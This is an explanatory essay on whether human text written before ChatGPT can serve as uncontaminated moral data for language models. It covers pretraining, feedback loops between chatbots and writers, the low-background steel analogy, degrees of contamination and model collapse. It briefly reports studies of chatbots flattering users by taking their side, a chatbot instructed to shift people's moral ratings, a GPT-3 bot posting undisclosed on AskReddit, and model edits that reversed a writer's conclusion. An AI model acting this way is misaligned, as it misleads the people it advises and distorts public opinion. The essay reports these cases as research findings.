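# Human Text from Before Chatbots as a Limited Source of Moral Data

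## What moral data is and how it reaches a language model

Pre-chatbot text is text that people wrote before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public. Since then, a growing share of new writing has come wholly or partly from ChatGPT and similar programs. Some people therefore treat the older text as a reserve and hope to find in it, among other things, a record of what people thought was right and wrong before a machine could help them express it.

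A language model is a program that predicts the next word in a stretch of text. A chatbot is a language model that its developers have prepared for conversation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a language model learns from examples; nobody writes its knowledge into it by hand. The model consists of layers of simple connected units, and the strength of each connection is called its weight. When the model gets an example wrong, the training procedure adjusts the weights a little.

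Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. Developers train the model to predict each next word in trillions of words of text from web pages, papers, computer code and other sources. A model that has learned what people find hard to forgive can better predict how a sentence that begins "She never forgave him for" will continue.

Later training turns this predictor into something that answers questions. Developers give the model sample questions with good answers to imitate. They may also show it pairs of answers with the better one marked, or have it write its own answers and reward those that score well. Human raters or another model can supply the marks and scores. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a setup in which Claude, the company's model, writes two answers to an invented request for relationship advice, and a second copy of Claude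 grades them against the company's written account of how the model should behave.

Much of a model's moral outlook seems to come from pretraining, the stage where an archive of old text would mostly be used. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) looked inside models for the five concerns of moral foundations theory in psychology (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity). It found that pretrained models already distinguished all five from one another and from ordinary social norms. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) also supports a pretraining origin, because it obtained moral labels from pretrained models without giving them any human labels to learn from. On a benchmark of everyday moral judgments, the results matched or beat those of models with human supervision.

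Later training can still decide which side a model takes. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that training on sample answers sets a model's values, and that the widely used sets of paired answers change them little afterwards, because the better and worse answers in a pair seldom differ much in their values. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the sample answers to survey questions on which two social groups disagree, such as Republicans and Democrats, raising one group's share of the answers from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. On the questions that the training covered, the models became more one-sided than their examples, though letting a model reason before it answered reduced the effect. Among one model's answers that matched either party's majority view, the Democratic share ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the examples. The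 study used small models and multiple-choice questions, but pretraining still seems to give a model the ability to tell one moral concern from another, while a fairly small set of chosen examples can determine its judgments.

### Three kinds of moral data

Moral data is text or recorded judgments from which a reader or a model can learn what people think is right, wrong, fair or owed, and why. It includes explicit verdicts, arguments and incidental descriptions, often in the same text.

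Some forums are built around explicit verdicts, such as "You were wrong to leave." On r/AmItheAsshole, a section of the discussion site Reddit, people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was at fault. The strangers reply with fixed codes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) lists these codes, including ones that mean the writer is in the wrong, everyone is, or nobody is. Codes are easy to count, and researchers have built datasets from them. But a code alone gives no reason for the verdict, so a model that learned only from codes would have little basis for judging a case when the facts changed.

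Arguments supply the reasons for moral conclusions. A newspaper editorial on assisted dying, for example, may claim that a dying patient is entitled to choose when to die, concede that frail people could feel pressured into it, and end by asking for a law with strict safeguards. Even a reader who rejects the conclusion learns which considerations the writer thought relevant and how much weight the writer gave each one.

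Incidental description is moral data that nobody set out to provide. For example, a novel might describe a widow who crosses the street to avoid a neighbour she owes money. Even if the book never calls debt wrong, the reader learns that people in that town found it shameful. This kind of data is probably far more common than the other two, and it is much harder to search for.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) suggests that models can learn from such reactions. It describes training models of several sizes on synthetic reactions written from the standpoint of a single belief. The models took up the belief, and sentences passed it on in proportion to how clearly they revealed it. This training data is very different from a collection of novels, where hundreds of characters disagree. But the result makes it hard to count only an archive's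 openly moral passages as its moral content.

### A broken promise on its way into a model

Suppose that in March 2019 a man writes to a public advice forum. He had promised to help his sister move house on a Saturday, but cancelled the evening before because a friend offered him a ticket to a match. He asks whether that was so bad. In the most popular reply, someone tells him he was wrong, more for telling her too late to find other help than for going to the match. He answers that he has not dared to ring her since. The thread now contains a verdict, an argument and, in his remark about not ringing her, some incidental description.

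Some weeks later a web crawler, a program that follows links and copies the pages it finds, reaches the thread. Common Crawl, an organisation that runs such a crawler, makes its copies available to anyone. What can happen next is unusually well documented for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers published the data and the recipe for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes starting with 104 of Common Crawl's collections, which held 252.6 billion documents. The collections ran to the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, so the pool contained text from before and after the release.

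The thread has to pass several filters. The developers removed spam and adult sites, as well as pages that were too short, too long, full of symbols or repetition, or not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates reduced these to 9.7 billion. When there were several near-identical copies, the developers kept the one crawled last, so a thread from 2019 may enter the corpus with a much later crawl date.

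They then sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics and gave each page a quality score using a small classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. The classifier learned from examples of good text that included plain-language answers from a Reddit forum and collections of chatbot conversations. A post that reads somewhat like a chatbot's answer may therefore have had a better chance of getting in, even if a person wrote it years earlier. About one in eighty documents from the original collections entered the pretraining mix, 3.15 billion in total, and web pages made up 76% of the mix. The developers set the mix's proportions by their effect on capability tests, which favoured science and software. On this account, the thread got in because it was in English, of a suitable length and reasonably well written, and nobody chose it for its moral content.

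During pretraining, a model learns from a forum reply by predicting it word by word. After "you were wrong to", it predicts what comes next, and its weights are adjusted slightly based on how the prediction compares with what the person wrote. A model may also learn from a person's words after another program has reworked them. In the stage after pretraining, for example, Olmo 3 drew 5.9% of its training material from synthetic questions and answers made from Reddit text.

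In 2025 a student asks a chatbot built in this way whether she did wrong to drop out of a flatmate's birthday dinner an hour before it began. The chatbot tells her that plans change, and that the late notice was the real problem. Nobody could show that the man's thread caused that answer, because thousands of other pages make the same point about late notice. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) traced an earlier Olmo model's answers to moral dilemmas back to documents with matching phrases. For answers in English, 96.4% of those documents came from pretraining and only 2.8% from later training, a gap that must be partly due to the size of the pretraining corpus. Only about 3% of the words in the answers repeated the training text verbatim. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), who built the tracing tool, also warn in *OLMoTrace* that a matching phrase does not prove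 influence. Training blends each post with many others, so the answer the student gets is closer to a habit of many writers than to the opinion of one.

### From the advice back to the crawl

The student finds the answer sensible. A month later, she sees a stranger on the same forum confess to cancelling a visit, and she replies, sincerely and in her own words, that plans change but late notice is what hurts people. The crawler returns and copies her reply, and the next model trains on it. This completes a feedback loop in which human text shaped a model, the model shaped a person, and the person's text shapes another model. Whether her reply counts as contaminated, meaning that it carries a language model's contribution while passing as a person's own, depends on how much influence one is willing to overlook.

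In about 6% of the Claude conversations that Anthropic sampled from March and April 2026, people asked for personal guidance. Relationships were the subject of 12% of those conversations. Anthropic says it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

Experiments offer some evidence that chatbots influence people's moral judgments. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, were less willing to make amends, and trusted the chatbot more. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that advice moved people's judgments whether or not it came with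 an argument.

The shift may also last. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, told a chatbot to push people's ratings of immoral acts up or down. Where it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.1 on a nine-point scale and was 7.0 two weeks later. The change was modest, the study had only 53 people, and the chatbot was instructed to persuade them. The chatbot also pushed ratings above the midpoint down and ratings below it up. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people are asked again, but the researchers report further analyses that exclude this explanation.

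Evidence for the whole loop is weaker. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes the loop much as the student's story does, and reports that diversity dropped suddenly, and stayed lower, after the release of new versions of GPT, the models behind ChatGPT. That timing fits a loop, but it doesn't trace any one opinion around it. A similar effect can also occur without further training. In the mathematical model of *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), the AI system never changes, but people write to one another through it, and its bias is amplified as they form their opinions. Both concerns differ from model collapse, in which models degrade because their training text came from other models. The student's forum could remain lively and well written while its members slowly came to share a chatbot's sense of what matters in a promise.

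### Why people look to moral text at all

One reason is that moral text records what people value. A mistaken view is as useful here as a wise one. A letter from 1955 defending the caning of schoolboys, for example, is excellent data about what people valued in 1955. Such a record is useful only if the writer really held the view and someone knows roughly who he was and when he wrote. The student's reply is a fair record of what she thinks now, but it is doubtful evidence of what people think unaided.

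Others read moral text as evidence about what is right. If many people have considered a question carefully and reached the same answer, that is some reason to believe it. Their judgments must be informed and independent as well as sincere, since a thousand people who repeat one adviser add little to what the adviser said. An argument, however, is no weaker for having come from a machine. It is also easy to move from treating text as a record of people's moral views to treating it as evidence of what is right without noticing. Farid and colleagues caution that a model's position is not correct just because it agrees with a community's values.

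Researchers also use moral text to check models. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from r/AmItheAsshole in which the community had voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models told the poster that they were not at fault in 51% of cases. The researchers say that the human answers in their study probably reflect prevailing American norms, and do not present them as a standard of ideal conduct.

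Old text works badly for a check, which needs text that the model has not already absorbed. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) assumed that models had trained extensively on that same forum, so it had the posts rewritten and kept only the 7.2% that a model never recognised as coming from there. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* instead used 2,939 posts from the first three months of 2025, which models were less likely to have seen. But newer posts are less trustworthy as a record of human judgment, because a person who posted in 2025 could have asked a chatbot for help with the wording, or for its opinion, before posting.

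The body of pre-chatbot text stopped growing when ChatGPT was released, and people have since faced situations that its writers never did. The central question is whether a frozen archive, one that contains nothing written after a fixed date, can supply moral input as circumstances change.

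## The comparison with low-background steel

People who want to save text from before chatbots often call it "low-background", a term borrowed from physics. Low-background steel gives off unusually little radiation, and for decades the surest way to get it was to find steel made before the first nuclear explosion in July 1945. The comparison is appealing because in both cases a contaminant entered the supply at a known date, so anything older should be free of it. But the history of the steel is more complicated than the popular version, and text differs from steel in ways that matter for moral data.

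### How steel became radioactive

Steelmakers blow gas through molten iron to burn off carbon. The Bessemer process, which was common until the 1950s, used ordinary air, which carried fallout after 1945. The main contaminant was cobalt-60, a radioactive form of cobalt. Sandia National Laboratories' *60Co Contamination in Iron and Steel* (2013) explains that cobalt bonds and melts much as iron does, so it stays in the metal, while radioactive caesium ends up in the dust and radium in the slag.

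Radioactive material also got into steel in ways other than fallout. From the 1950s, furnace operators set small cobalt-60 pellets into the brick lining of blast furnaces and measured the radiation from outside. When the lining wore away, the pellets dropped into the iron, and operators could tell from the falling reading that they should shut the furnace down. Lost medical and industrial radiation sources also entered steel with scrap metal. In 1983, at least 25 curies of cobalt-60, most likely from scrap, ended up in more than 100 tons of steel at the Auburn Steel Company in New York State. Mills melt old steel to make new steel, so traces from one batch pass into later ones.

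This doesn't matter for a bridge or a car, but it does for instruments that measure very faint radiation, because a gamma ray from an instrument's own walls looks the same as one it is meant to detect. *A Historically Significant Shield for In Vivo Measurements* (Lynch, 2007) describes rooms at US Department of Energy sites where staff measure traces of radioactive material inside people's bodies, behind shields made of steel from before the Second World War. Physicists searching for dark matter have an even harder task, because the event they are looking for may happen once a year in a tonne of detector.

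Old warships were a convenient source of low-background steel. In 1919 Admiral Ludwig von Reuter scuttled the German fleet at Scapa Flow in Scotland to keep it from the British, and salvors later recovered steel from the wrecks. Other steel came from ships that had never sunk. Electronic Design's *Why Pre-Nuclear Steel Matters for Ultra-Sensitive Radiation Detectors* describes a shielded room that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built with hull plating about 30 centimetres thick from the scrapped battleship USS Indiana.

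It is less clear how much fallout got into ordinary steel. The US National Bureau of Standards worried that fallout would make metals unsuitable for detectors, and between 1964 and 1969 its staff measured the radioactivity of aluminium, steel and copper from some thirty plants in North America and one in Argentina. Railway rails were useful samples because makers stamp the year on them. In *Low-Level Radioactivity Measurements on Aluminum, Steel and Copper*, Rodriguez-Pasqués, Steinberg and colleagues found no dramatic jump in the yearly averages during the period of heavy fallout. The few Argentine samples were much like the rest, although fallout there was five to ten times lower. The researchers concluded that the radioactivity was probably natural.

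Their equipment may have missed the fallout. The lowest activity they report, 0.02 picocuries per gram, is about 700 times the level of cobalt-60 in the steel that physicists later ordered for PandaX-II, a dark-matter detector. Contamination too low for the Bureau's counters to detect could still have ruined a later experiment.

Most of the need for old steel has passed. At its peak, fallout from atmospheric tests added about 4% to the natural level of radiation. The added radiation began to fall after the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and was down to about 0.2% by 2008. Cobalt-60 loses half its activity every 5.3 years, so only about one part in four thousand of what a 1962 test released remains. Sandia no longer counts fallout as a significant source of cobalt-60 in steel. Physicists with the strictest requirements now order purpose-made metal, such as the PandaX-II steel, or choose a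 very pure titanium alloy, as was done for the LUX-ZEPLIN detector. For text, the counterpart to these new metals would be new writing that someone has certified as human.

### From shipwrecks to text

People began applying the comparison to text within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Kyle McDonald, an artist who works with code, made it in a post in December 2022. The same month, a user of Hacker News, a forum for programmers, asked whether AI had ended the internet's "low background radiation" era. In March 2023 John Graham-Cumming, then chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, registered a web domain named after the steel and began to list sources of older material there, according to The Register (2025). He announced the site on his blog in June 2025, in a post titled *Low-background Steel: content without AI contamination*.

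The site points to collections that other people keep, including a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022, Project Gutenberg's public-domain books, the Library of Congress's photograph archive, and the Arctic Code Vault, a snapshot of open-source software that GitHub buried in a former coal mine in February 2020. Nobody chose these for their moral content. Project Gutenberg's novels must contain a great deal of it, mostly as incidental description, while the code vault presumably has almost none.

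frontpage carries a copy of the Hacker News discussion that followed the announcement. Graham-Cumming wrote there that he was not "allergic" to AI content and had wanted to "keep track of stuff that we know humans made". He also recalled POPFile, an email filter that he had built in the early 2000s. When POPFile was fairly certain that a message was spam, it could train on that message as if a person had labelled it. To his surprise, this worked well.

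That anecdote doesn't fit well with the fear that usually accompanies the steel comparison, that training on machine output leads to model collapse. Another participant pointed out that developers routinely train smaller models on the output of larger ones, with good results. If the goal is a capable model, some machine-made text may do no harm, just as a little cobalt does no harm in a bridge. Clean material matters most when someone wants to measure the same thing that the contaminant imitates. A body counter measures radiation, so its walls must not add any. Similarly, text used to study what people think about a broken promise should not contain a chatbot's opinion of it.

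### The end of wordfreq

Wordfreq is the closest thing on Graham-Cumming's list to a measuring instrument. It is a dataset of word frequencies in many languages, which Robyn Speer compiled from web pages and other online sources. The data stop in 2021. In a 2024 statement explaining why wordfreq would get no more updates, the first reason Speer gave was that generative AI had "polluted the data". Speer wrote, "I don't think anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans."

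Speer's example was the word "delve". Citing Philip Shapira, who had looked into its use, Speer reported that ChatGPT uses the word more than people ever have, and that this had raised its overall frequency about tenfold. A dataset that included this rise would misrepresent human English. Leaving the word out would not help much, because a model that overuses one word presumably also shifts the frequencies of thousands of others by smaller amounts.

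The headline of 404 Media's *Project Analyzing Human Language Usage Shuts Down* gave pollution as the reason, but Speer had two other reasons for ending wordfreq. One was that data had become harder to get. Reddit had stopped providing public archives of its posts and now sold them at a price Speer thought only OpenAI would pay, and X, formerly Twitter, no longer made its raw data available. The other was that Speer did not want to work on anything that could help generative AI or be mistaken for it. People had become suspicious of anyone who collected text in bulk, and Speer thought they were right to be. Even a perfect test for AI text would therefore probably not have kept wordfreq going.

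Anyone who tried to track moral opinion in the same way would run into all three problems, and the first would be worse. A word that chatbots overuse shows up in a count, but an excuse they often suggest for cancelling on a sister would be much harder to find, because people made the same excuse long before chatbots existed and worded it in many different ways.

### Where the comparison breaks down

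A buyer who doubts the age of a piece of steel can test a sample with a radiation counter, but there is often no such check for text. Rickard (2023) made the comparison in *The Low-Background Steel of AI* and called the output of AI models "relatively undetectable". He added that workers on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon service where researchers pay people to label data, were already using language models for their tasks. That would affect recorded moral judgments as well as essays and forum posts. The tenfold rise of "delve" shows that contamination can be obvious across a whole corpus, but it can't be used to determine whether a particular person who wrote "delve" had help from a model.

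Researchers therefore have to rely mostly on a text's date to judge whether a chatbot helped write it. Dates are useful for steel too. Electronic Design notes that old steel is attractive partly because its radioactive history is easier to understand. But physicists can test whether the date is a reliable guide. The Bureau of Standards did so with its stamped rails and did not find the expected jump. A researcher can seldom run a similar test on a forum post from 2023, so she may throw it out because of its date even if its author wrote it without any help.

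The second difference is that cobalt-60 decays. Once governments had largely stopped testing bombs in the open air, the problem shrank without anyone cleaning up the steel. A page that a chatbot wrote in 2023 will still be AI text in 2063, and later measurements confirm that the amount of AI text on the web is still increasing. *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* argues that future training sets will invariably include some of it because companies keep scraping the internet.

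Scrap steel is a better parallel here than fallout. A mill that melts contaminated scrap passes the cobalt on to its next product, and a crawler that copies AI text passes it on to the next model. But the cobalt loses radioactivity each year, whereas a moral opinion can become stronger because people who adopt it from a chatbot repeat it in their own words.

### What was already in the old web

Neither steel nor text was clean before its cutoff, although the comparison suggests that both were. The Bureau of Standards judged that the radioactivity it found was probably natural, so older metal could have contained it too. Even pre-war steel can be too radioactive for the most sensitive detectors.

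The web before 2022 had impurities too. In a discussion thread opened by tomthe, *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, a commenter argued that search engines had spoiled the web long before language models did. In the commenter's view, people were already writing for a machine when they used single-sentence paragraphs and repeated keywords to rank well on Google. This is one person's opinion, but the style was familiar from recipe pages in 2019. A columnist in Lab News' *Lab Babble* considers pre-2022 content precious but concedes that a lot of it is rubbish.

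Machines produced some of the text from before chatbots. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a widely used training corpus made from a web crawl of April 2019. Google's patent search contributed more text than any other website, and some of its patents were machine translations from other languages. Patents contain little moral data, but machine translation of a novel or a sermon can change who is blamed for what.

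Two other cases come much closer to moral text. In October 2020 *MIT Technology Review* reported that a program running on GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, had spent a week posting about once a minute on AskReddit, one of Reddit's largest forums. When someone asked people who had had suicidal thoughts what had helped them, the program posted a reply crediting its parents, and readers voted it up. The second case involved no language model of this kind. In 2021 the New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million public comments sent to the US Federal Communications Commission in 2017 about net neutrality were fake. One college student had used software to submit 7.7 million of them. A model trained on those comments would have learned much of what Americans supposedly thought internet companies owed their customers from that student's fake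 submissions.

The cutoff is still useful. A single bot on AskReddit was news in 2020 because it was unusual, and it would hardly be news now. But the two cases show that an early date rules out only one of several sources of false testimony, free public chatbots. Someone who wants to know what people sincerely believed still needs to find out who wrote the text and why.

### How far a fixed stock can go

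A piece of steel from a wreck can go into only one shield, while a million people can copy the same text archive and leave it intact. The supply of this steel is limited, and some of the ships are war graves. News stories often blame the looting of such wrecks on demand for their steel. In *Is Pre-Nuclear Steel Behind WWII Ship Targeting?*, Jones, Berry and Richardson examine that claim against the science.

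Old text can still disappear if nobody copies it in time. Rajiv (2025), in *The New Pre-Nuclear Steel*, wanted to cite a tweet in which Graham-Cumming had compared pre-ChatGPT content to low-background steel, but it was no longer available. Text can also survive but be inaccessible, as Speer found with Reddit. The supply of old text is therefore finite, although using it does not deplete it. It may shrink through neglect or restricted access, and it can grow only when someone digitises or releases an old document.

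The supply of human text is still very large. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that models process, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes text too poor for training and allows for using the rest more than once. The paper projected that, if the trends of the time continued, developers would be training on the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032. A 2022 version had predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026, so these dates depend heavily on what counts as usable. Neither version separates text from before and after ChatGPT's release.

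A developer who has used everything can train on it again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, ran about 400 training runs, with models of up to 9 billion parameters, to see how much the repeats are worth. They fitted this formula:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the amount of distinct text, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant, estimated at about 15.4. D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have had the same effect. Four passes over an archive are worth about 3.7 archives of fresh text, so the first few repeats are almost as useful as fresh text. Sixteen passes are worth only about 10.6 archives. No matter how many times the developer repeats the text, D′ never exceeds about 16.4 times U.

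Better training methods can get more out of the same text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained on just 200 million tokens, with much stronger safeguards against memorisation, and combined several models. They estimated that their best recipe needed about a fifth as much data as the standard one. It is uncertain whether the same reduction holds at the scale of a commercial model. A model can also rewrite old text as new exercises, as Olmo 3's developers did with Reddit posts, but this adds model-written text to an archive that was valued for containing none.

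All these results concern how well a model predicts text in general, and nobody seems to have run the same experiments on moral judgment. The formula also treats fresh text as more of the same kind. A second pass over the advice forums of 2019 may help a model learn what people in 2019 thought about broken promises, but it adds no new opinions. Even sixteen passes would help little with a question that people first faced in 2024, unless an older case happens to resemble it.

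No one appears to have measured what share of the stock is moral text, either. Olmo 3's developers sorted web pages into 24 topics, which include religion, politics and social life but not morality. Any figure would depend on how moral text is defined, because a count of explicit verdicts would leave out a scene in which a widow crosses the street to avoid her creditor. As a rough guess, if one token in ten thousand belonged to an openly moral passage, the lowest estimate of the stock, 100 trillion tokens, would contain 10 billion tokens of such text. That would fill 100,000 books of 100,000 tokens each, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime.

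## What makes a moral text contaminated

A contaminated text passes as a person's own, but a language model contributed to it. That contribution can be anything from the whole text to a distant influence on the writer, and how much it matters depends on what it replaced. A text's date shows at most whether a chatbot could have contributed.

### Five degrees of contamination

A retired bus driver whose wife died of motor neurone disease writes to a local newspaper to oppose legalising euthanasia. In November, he writes, she begged him to help her die, and by February she was glad that he had refused. He doubts that any law could account for such a change of mind.

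The letter is fully generated if a model wrote it from a one-line request and the man only signed it. His wife may never have changed her mind, or never have existed, so the letter is worthless as testimony. If he read it carefully before signing, his signature still shows which side he is on. A reader can also still assess the argument, since considering whether dying people change their minds doesn't require knowing who raised the point. Something similar has already happened to expert judgments. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference that forbade reviewers to generate their reviews. Each paper had one review by a person and one that a detection program attributed to a model. The generated reviews scored the papers a point higher on average and gave less weight to clarity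 and significance.

In an edit for style, the man writes the letter himself and asks a model to tidy it up. The model may only correct a few spelling mistakes, but it can also change how sure he sounds, which is part of his moral view. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. One student had concluded that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready". A model asked only to correct the grammar reversed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It also dropped the "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently. When asked for general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60%. A revision like that might change "my wife" to "patients" in the bus driver's letter, which would then lose the story of that winter.

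A model can also suggest an argument that a person then puts into words. Suppose the man already opposes euthanasia and asks a chatbot for reasons. It suggests that frail patients may feel they are a burden, and he writes this up himself and leaves out his wife. The wording and the verdict are his, but the letter no longer shows what moved him. A count of how often people raise the burden argument will also be too high, because other people who asked probably got the same suggestion. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who used ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas became more alike.

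The model's influence may come even earlier. Perhaps the man was undecided in spring, discussed the question with a chatbot over several evenings, came out against euthanasia, and wrote his letter by hand in autumn. The letter is sincere and a good record of what he now believes, but we can't tell from it where his own experience would have led him without the chatbot, and he may not know either. The same is true of the student who learned from a chatbot that late notice is what hurts and later repeated it on a forum.

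In the most indirect form of contamination, the letter writer has never used a chatbot, but his daughter, his doctor and half of his bereavement group have. Nobody could point to a sentence in his letter that would have been different without their chatbot use. The loss of independence appears only when someone adds his letter to a thousand others and treats them all as separate opinions. This form of contamination affects almost everyone who talks to other people, so it is useless for sorting individual letters.

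The degrees of contamination are ordered by where a chatbot's influence enters, from the text itself back to the writer's surroundings, and not by how serious they are. A careless grammar edit can reverse a conclusion that a suggested argument would have left unchanged.

### Wording and verdict

A text can have contaminated wording and an uncontaminated verdict. Suppose a care worker from Poland has firm views on euthanasia but writes English poorly. She explains her position to a chatbot in Polish, has it write a letter in English, and checks with a colleague that every claim in the letter is hers. A researcher compiling word frequencies should exclude this letter, but one studying what care workers think about euthanasia can keep it.

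The bus driver's handwritten letter is the reverse case. He wrote every word himself, but his evenings with the chatbot may have strongly influenced his verdict. A program that checks only the wording would probably flag the care worker's letter and pass the bus driver's, which is the opposite of what most uses of moral data require.

Letting a model choose the wording can also change the verdict. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and allowed 55 of them to use a model. Those who relied on it heavily took a neutral position 68.9% more often than people who had no model. Those who only consulted it, or hardly used it, wrote essays much like the unaided ones. Participants chose how much to use the model, so people with weak opinions may have relied on it more. The heavy users felt that their essays were less in their own voice, yet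 they were about as satisfied with them as everyone else. A writer's approval is therefore weak evidence that a generated letter still expresses the writer's view.

### Many opinions from one source

Contamination matters most because it makes opinions less independent, even when they are sincere. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) explains that the average of many people's estimates tends to be more accurate than any one person's, provided that their errors go in different directions and cancel. Errors from a shared source add up instead.

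Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of independent opinions that would give the same precision as the opinions actually collected:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of opinions and r is the correlation between any two of them. When r is 0, knowing one letter's verdict doesn't help a reader predict another's beyond the general level of support, and when r is 1, all the letters must agree. Agreement alone does not raise r, so nine people in ten can oppose euthanasia with r at 0 if each of them reached that view separately.

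*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives the formula for groups of AI agents, and the algebra is the same for people. If each opinion is in favour with probability p and against otherwise, its variance is p(1 − p). The variance of the average of n opinions is a sum divided by n². Each opinion adds p(1 − p) to the sum, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds r times p(1 − p). The result is p(1 − p)/n multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)r. Independent opinions would give p(1 − p)/n alone, so the effective sample size is n divided by that multiplier.

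Suppose a newspaper receives 1,000 letters about euthanasia. If r is 0.01, the divisor is 10.99 and the letters count as about 91 independent ones. If r is 0.05, the divisor is 50.95 and they count as about 20. With opinion evenly split, the 95% margin of error on the share in favour would grow from 3 percentage points to 10 in the first case and 22 in the second. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody appears to have measured r for letters of this kind. More letters would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 20 when r is 0.05.

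Clemen and Winkler showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Asking several different chatbots may therefore add little independent information. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine were worth about two independent votes, and adding more models of the same sort could not have raised that figure above about 2.6. The overlap may be larger or smaller for moral questions.

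An obvious objection is that people have never formed moral views alone. A priest's sermon against euthanasia could prompt a dozen letters within days, and parties and newspapers influenced their members and readers in similar ways. Letters from before chatbots therefore also cluster around shared influences, so an archive of them isn't a collection of independent moral views.

But a chatbot reaches many communities at once, and the formula shows why that matters. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that the 1,000 letters come from 50 parishes, 20 from each, with a correlation of 0.2 within a parish and zero between parishes. The divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8, so the letters are worth about 208 independent ones. Now add a source that everyone consults, which creates a correlation of just 0.05 between letters from different parishes. The divisor rises by 980 × 0.05 to 53.8, and the letters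 are worth about 19 independent ones. The weaker correlation has a much larger effect because it links each letter to 980 others instead of 19.

National broadcasters and world religions also reached people across many parishes, so a widely shared source isn't entirely new. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) identifies speed, scale and opacity as the differences. Opacity is probably the firmest of these. An editor who gets twelve similar letters from one parish can guess that they share a source and discount them, but she has no such clue when the letters come from strangers in twelve towns who have each asked a chatbot. However, Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots often take the side of the person they are talking to, so two people who disagree about euthanasia might both become more confident and still disagree as much as before.

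The objection refutes the idea that older opinions were independent and newer ones are not. But it does not refute the narrower claim that chatbots add a correlation between communities that readers can't easily see or correct for. The size of this correlation is unknown, but if it is even a few hundredths, large collections of recent opinions are worth much less than the same number of independent opinions.

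### Model collapse

Developers also worry about contamination because training models on other models' output can cause model collapse. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the basic mechanism with a die. Someone who rolls a fair die ten times has about a 16% chance of never rolling a 2. If that happens and they reweight the die to match those ten rolls, the chance of a 2 becomes zero, and no later rolls can bring it back. Rare opinions can disappear in the same way. If one letter in 1,000 takes a particular position on euthanasia, a random sample of 1,000 letters will miss it about 37% of the time.

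*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) adds two sources of error. A model may be too simple to represent its data, and training may fail to find the best fit. All three errors can build up from one generation of models to the next. Models first lose rare cases (early collapse), and later their output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data (late collapse).

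In their main language experiment, they trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles and had it write a continuation for every passage. They trained the next generation on these continuations, a dataset of the same size as the original, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts real text. The first model scored 34. When later generations saw none of the original articles, their perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, the damage was minor.

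Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new text on the web does not replace the old. They trained series of small language models and found that error on test text rose with each generation when each model's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when they kept the original data and added each model's output to it. They proved a matching result for a simple statistical model. With replacement, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, the error added in round i is proportional to 1/i², so the total never exceeds 1.65 times the first round's error.

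The language experiments did not show that human variety survives, because their "real" text was a set of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In a separate test on photographs of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but did not stop it. The generated faces still differed in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses disappeared. A collection of moral opinion could presumably keep its most common views and lose the less common ones in the same way.

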